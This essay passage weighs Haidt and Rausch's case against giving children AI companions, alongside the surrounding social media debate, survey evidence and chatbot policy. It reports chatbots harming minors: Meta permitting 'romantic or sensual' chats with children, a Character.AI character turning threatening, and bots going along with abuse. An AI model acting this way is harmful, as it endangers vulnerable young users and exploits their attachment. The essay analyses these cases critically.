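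The plan doesn't show that Haidt's critics were working for Meta. Odgers says the company never approached her to shape what she says in public, and Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, found no direct reference to her in the unsealed notes. Even if Meta liked her arguments, that wouldn't affect how good they are.

### The dispute in 2026

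Odgers restated her case in a TED talk in April 2026. UC Irvine's *Stop blaming the phone* reports her saying that social media doesn't show up as a major cause of symptoms in her long-running studies of adolescents, and that caregivers' mental health is "by far the strongest predictor" of children's mental health. Between 1999 and 2020, 1.2 million American children lost a parent to drugs or guns. She would tax technology companies to pay for counselors, teachers and places for teenagers to go. She also disputes that a ban has few downsides, because some teenagers go online to escape adults who are harming them at home.

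Her explanation doesn't easily fit Rausch's international findings, because American overdoses can't account for rising distress among girls in Norway or New Zealand. The best predictor of which children are unhappy also isn't necessarily the reason more of them are unhappy than before. Platformer also objected that she had left out serious discussion of direct harms, the part of Rausch's case that depends least on disputed statistics.

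The argument has increasingly moved to policy and the courts. A jury recently found Meta and Google liable for harming young users' mental health. In April, Haidt and Rausch presented their seven lines of evidence in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* as a guide for the thousands of similar cases to come. Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026) called the post a victory lap and cited a new Pew study against it.

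On 27 July Ravi Iyer, Haidt and Rausch published "Australia's Social Media Policy Is Succeeding" in After Babel. Australia's minimum age of 16 had been in force for less than eight months, which is very little time for any change in mental health to appear in national figures. Odgers draws the opposite conclusion from the early Australian evidence, and thinks the restrictions let the companies avoid responsibility.

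Rausch co-wrote two more posts in September, with rather different aims according to their After Babel listings. The subtitle of the 17 September post, on phone-free schools, offers "the evidence on all sides". The 23 September post, on social media, is about how to answer people who "still claim that this is all just a moral panic". Many researchers who doubt the team's conclusions don't claim it is a moral panic. In November, *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) called parents' worries understandable but reported only a weak link between time on social media and anxiety or depression.

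Jeff Hancock of Stanford, one of those doubters, is now working with the lab. He led a review of 226 studies that found no association between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch had criticized the review for combining different outcomes, because its separate correlations for anxiety (0.18) and depression (0.13) were larger. Hancock still thinks social media has benefits and is only one of many contributors to the crisis. But in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026) announced a regular survey that will ask American teenagers which harms they have encountered on each platform. The survey could provide better evidence on product safety than company leaks do, but it comes too late to measure what happened in the early 2010s.

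## How did the team turn to AI and children, and what does Rausch argue?

Rausch came to AI through his work on video games. He had led the book's research on boys, who spend more time gaming than girls do. On 21 July 2025, he and Bennett Sippel published *It's Not Just a Game Anymore* on After Babel. They argue that game companies now profit by keeping children playing and paying. Companies used to sell a finished game once, for about $60, but the most popular games now cost little or nothing to start and never end. In one online game, 1.5 percent of players supplied 90 percent of the revenue. Sippel logged in to Roblox with an account registered as under 13, and in ten minutes he saw what he considered predatory behavior and several prompts to spend money.

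The two conceded that light gaming doesn't seem to raise the risk of depression and that some games teach useful skills, but they noted that most of this research concerned the older kind of game. They advised parents to play a game themselves before allowing it, to prefer games with one upfront price, and to keep games out of the bedroom. They wanted companies to check identities as banks do. The essay doesn't discuss chatbots. It tells parents that they needn't refuse video games, whereas the advice on AI companions four months later was to refuse them all.

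### The AI essays of 2025

The newsletter ran five essays on AI in August 2025, all by guests. Haidt and Rausch introduced the first, a 6 August essay by Mandy McLean, an AI developer and former high school teacher. They called the industry's record "terrible" but wrote that nobody yet knew how AI companions would shape children's emotional development. They also introduced the second, a 14 August essay by the computer scientists Kristina Lerman and Minh Duc Chu. They asked whether AI friends would rescue young people from loneliness or make them more solitary, and left the question open.

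On 20 August, Rausch alone introduced the third post, by the law professor Gaia Bernstein. His short note appears to be the only statement on AI that he has signed by himself. In it he writes that the first two posts had "established the numerous risks" of AI companions to adolescents, which is more than their writers had claimed. McLean says in *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We’re Giving It Our Hearts* that there is little published research on teenagers, and Lerman and Chu say in *Artificial Intimacy* that "we still know very little" about how children and adolescents respond.

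Casey Mock, a former head of policy at the Center for Humane Technology, followed on 22 August with an essay about Meta. The last of the five, *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, came out on 26 August. It was by Sherry Turkle, who has long written about how technology affects conversation, and Haidt alone signed the introduction.

In late November, as parents were buying Christmas presents, Haidt and Rausch published *Don’t Give Your Child Any AI Companions* in After Babel. The central advice begins "my message to parents is simple", and "my" presumably refers to Haidt, since the newsletter is his. Rausch put his name to the article, so it's fair to treat the argument as his view too, though he may not have written those words.

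At the end of the year, Haidt and colleagues wrote that the lab was "expanding its scope well beyond" the debate over social media and mental health, and they listed AI chatbots, gambling and video games among the newsletter's topics. The work published under Rausch's name since then is still mostly about social media: the World Happiness Report chapter, the defense of Australia's age limit, and the September reply to skeptics. None of the twelve posts After Babel published between 9 April and 11 August 2026 has AI in its title.

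He and Haidt returned to AI briefly on 8 June, when they introduced a chapter by the historian David Courtwright. Courtwright uses the term "limbic capitalism" for industries that profit by getting people to overconsume things the brain finds rewarding. In After Babel, Haidt and Rausch wrote that "we know for certain" AI will supercharge limbic capitalism, because companies have to earn back enormous investments. Companies do face that pressure, but its effect on children is a forecast.

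Haidt has said more without Rausch, in a TED talk and an interview. He posted the talk, "Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic", on 2 June. In October the policy writer Abby McCloskey interviewed him for Brookings' *Parenting in an AI revolution* (2026). According to its summary, he sees AI as the largest disrupter of childhood yet.

### The argument, step by step

The introduction of 6 August and the November essay make much the same case. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

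1. Some of the companies now building chatbots for children have already harmed children with social media.
2. These companies make money by keeping users engaged, whether or not that is good for them.
3. Chatbots will replace the human relationships that children need in order to develop.
4. Nobody can fully explain why chatbots behave as they do, so nobody can promise that they will behave well.
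5. People should presume that a technology which radically alters childhood is harmful until someone shows that it is safe.

From these, the essay concludes that parents should give children no AI companions and no AI toys.

The evidence from the companies' records is strongest against Meta. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a 200-page internal document that permitted Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Mock (2025) writes in *Meta's AI Companion Policy Is Outrageous* that Meta's legal and public policy teams and its chief ethicist had approved it. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the passages were erroneous and that the company had removed them. Mock answers that deleting lines from a document doesn't change how a trained model behaves, and he wants Meta to show what it changed in the product. The November essay cites the document without giving Meta's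 reply.

That record is much weaker evidence about Character.AI or OpenAI, which didn't build the social networks that the book blames. (The team wrote of "many of the same companies" in August, but only "some" in November.) Evidence about these firms has to come from their chatbots, and some of it does. McLean opened a Character.AI account as an 18-year-old and tried four characters that the app recommended, one of which turned threatening when she tried to leave a romantic scene. She then registered as a 13-year-old and could still talk to three of the four, including that one. She also recounts the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother's lawsuit gives one side's account of what caused his death, while McLean's test is narrower but could have been repeated by anyone.

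The claim about engagement is plausible, though the comparison with social media is looser than the essay suggests. A social network sells advertising, so each extra minute earns it money. A chatbot subscription costs the same however long a teenager talks, and the company has to pay for the computing power behind every reply. Such a company needs users attached enough to subscribe and keep subscribing. McLean describes free versions with delays, message limits and memory lapses that users can pay to remove. An incentive to build attachment could be worse for a lonely child than an incentive to maximize minutes, but it may need different rules. The November essay treats the business models as settled, whereas Bernstein, in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, says they are "still in flux", which is why she wants to regulate early.

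The team's confidence most exceeds its evidence on the premise that chatbots will replace human relationships. In August Haidt and Rausch asked whether chatbots would make young people lonelier. By November they wrote "we can be confident" that chatbots would replace human relationships rather than add to them. Their November essay cites no study that would explain the change. McLean cites a survey of 1,006 adult users of the companion app Replika, in which 8 percent said it had displaced their in-person relationships, rising to 13 percent among those in crisis. People may not notice such a change in themselves, and the results may not apply to children, but these figures hardly suggest that replacement is the usual result.

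An experiment at Uppsala University, published in September 2026, addresses the question more directly. The researchers gave six- and eight-year-olds 21 questions and had them choose whether a parent or ChatGPT should answer. The parent waited in a nearby room, reachable by smartphone, while ChatGPT spoke aloud from an iPad. For questions about other people's moods and motives, the children chose ChatGPT more often than the parent, according to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026). So young children are willing to ask a machine social questions, at least when an adult has put one in front of them. The experiment didn't measure whether they talk to their parents less as a result.

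What a chatbot would replace also matters. A child who talks to one instead of a friend loses something they wouldn't lose if it replaced watching videos. The Anxious Generation argues that teenagers had lost much of their time with friends before chatbots arrived. If that's right, some of the time spent on chatbots will replace other screen time.

The essay argues that chatbots are unpredictable, and it is right that developers train language models rather than writing out their behavior line by line. It compares chatbots to intelligent aliens who seem friendly, and asks whether anyone would send children off to play with them. But people can test a thing they can't explain. Doctors prescribed useful drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, because trials had shown what the drugs did. Unpredictability is a good reason to test chatbots thoroughly before children use them, and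 again after each update, but it doesn't show what those tests would find.

That leaves the presumption of harm, and I think most of the conclusion hangs on it.

This premise is nearly enough on its own to justify refusing every product, while the other four alone support only caution and regulation. In the World Happiness Report chapter, Haidt and Rausch took on the burden of proving that social media was probably harmful. Here they put the burden of proof on the other side. They reason that scientific consensus can take decades, by which time a generation has grown up.

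The rule is sensible for a parent choosing a present, because a child loses very little by not owning a talking bear. It's harder to apply as public policy, because somebody has to decide that a technology "radically" alters childhood before it has done so, and nobody can show long-term safety for children unless some children use the product. Drug regulators deal with the second problem through staged trials. Haidt and Rausch don't say what evidence would satisfy them.

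All five premises rely on the analogy with social media, which gives them only as much certainty as the case against social media has. Critics such as Candice Odgers don't accept that case, and Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, cited her in July 2026 when he called it a moral panic. AI companions also differ from phones under the team's own theory. The book treats phones as a collective action problem, but a teenager without an AI companion misses much less than one without a phone, so one family can refuse AI companions by itself. But Bernstein points out that children talk to chatbots in private, and parents are less likely to find out.

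### The evidence on AI companions

The November essay and the guest essays draw mainly on four studies.

| Study | People | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media (2025) | Americans aged 13–17 | Nationally representative survey | 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% were regular users |
| Four-week trial | 981 adults | Randomized trial, but this finding is a correlation | Heavier use went with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with people |
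| Lerman and Chu | Reddit users | Over 30,000 excerpts of chatbot conversations | More than a quarter of the dialogues contained serious harm, such as harassment or references to self-harm |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Chatbot users | Correlational | Using chatbots for companionship went with lower well-being |

The survey shows that many teenagers have tried these products. Nearly a third said that talking to an AI was at least as satisfying as talking to a person, including 10 percent who found it more satisfying. Michael Robb, of Common Sense Media, reports that a third of companion users had chosen the AI over a person for a serious conversation, and that a third had felt uncomfortable with something it said. Mock's essay states that a third of users "prefer their AI companion to human relationships", but the survey doesn't show this.

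McLean reports a link with heavier use in the trial, which sounds like the strongest evidence in the table, but lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more. The link was stronger among people who already felt lonely, which fits either explanation. Zhang and colleagues' study has the same problem, since the association was concentrated among people who had small offline networks, used chatbots intensively and disclosed a lot about themselves.

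Lerman and Chu caution that people post the conversations they find memorable or unsettling, so parents can't use the share of posts that contain harm to judge how often a typical conversation goes wrong. The excerpts are more useful for showing what chatbots do when one does. The bots mirrored the user's mood, which was comforting when the user was sad, but they also went along with abuse where a friend might have objected.

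None of the four compares children who use AI companions with children who don't. In a note to the November essay, Haidt and Rausch acknowledge that the research is "still very sparse" and that several short-term studies found benefits, including less loneliness and, in a few cases, fewer depressive symptoms or suicidal thoughts. They discount these findings because most of the studies tested therapy-style or task-oriented chatbots, and because the studies compared chatbots with being alone or watching YouTube instead of with human company. The first objection is good, but the second depends on the child, since a teenager who is miserable at two in the morning may have nobody to talk to. They add that no study has shown lasting effects, which is true of harm as well as benefit.

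Surveys from autumn 2026 have added data on children and AI. The JED Foundation, a youth mental health organization, asked middle and high school students about their use of AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026), 57 percent used it when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, and those who turned to it while struggling or for companionship reported more loneliness, anxiety and depression. These findings don't establish whether AI use makes children feel worse or children who feel worse turn to AI, a problem Odgers also raises about social media. Only 12 percent said they used AI for friendship or companionship, far below the 72 percent who had ever tried an AI companion, so estimates of the problem's scale depend a good deal on how a survey words the question.

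There is even less evidence on AI toys. Spichak (2026) reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that there is almost no research on how they affect young children's brain development, although companies have sold millions of them. Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children aged five and under and urges caution from six to twelve, a more graded rule than the team's. In *When AI Goes to the Nursery*, the psychologist Hirsh-Pasek (2026) recommends discussing social companions separately from products that support learning. The November essay's advice against AI toys does not make this distinction.

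### Should the law keep children away from chatbots?

State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, many of which borrow from the campaign against social media. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls this borrowing a mistake. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, she argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans have been ineffective for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. One academic in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* also opposes a wholesale ban, arguing that AI companionship sometimes has real value, and worries that focusing on age checks would leave adults with little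 protection. However, the academic shares the team's concern about companies that profit when people spend longer with an AI companion.

The November essay gives advice that parents can follow without any law, which partly answers the argument. But the argument still applies to Rausch. He had already called for age and identity verification in games, and the newsletter's guests want legal limits on AI companions for minors.

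Bernstein has the better reply. She concedes that early rules may block benefits nobody has discovered yet, but says that an age limit could be temporary, or that lawmakers could instead restrict particular features, such as sending children constant notifications, praising them excessively or professing attachment to them. Children could still use such a chatbot for homework. Maloney, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes something similar: chatbots for children that don't present themselves as people by default. Such rules would also cover general-purpose chatbots, which matters because the JED figures suggest that many students seek comfort from AI without thinking of it as a companion.

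By March 2026 Character.AI was capping use by under-18s at two hours a day, banning open-ended chats and phasing out teenagers' access, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). In August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with added safety features for ages 13 to 17. McCloskey (2026), in *There's only one way to make AI safe for kids*, objects that such features mostly deal with harmful content, while she worries more about AI's effects on teenagers' thinking and social development. Haidt and Rausch's argument about replacement implies the same objection, since a chatbot free of harmful content could still take the place of a friend.

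A teen version also protects only the children the company identifies as children. Nonalgorithmic reports that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion, although most of the popular apps set a minimum age of 13. Ambrose could cite this as proof that age limits fail, and Rausch could cite it as proof that companies need to check users' ages. Feature rules that apply only to minors still require companies to find out who is a minor, and rules that apply to everyone by default will require adults who want a companion to prove their age.
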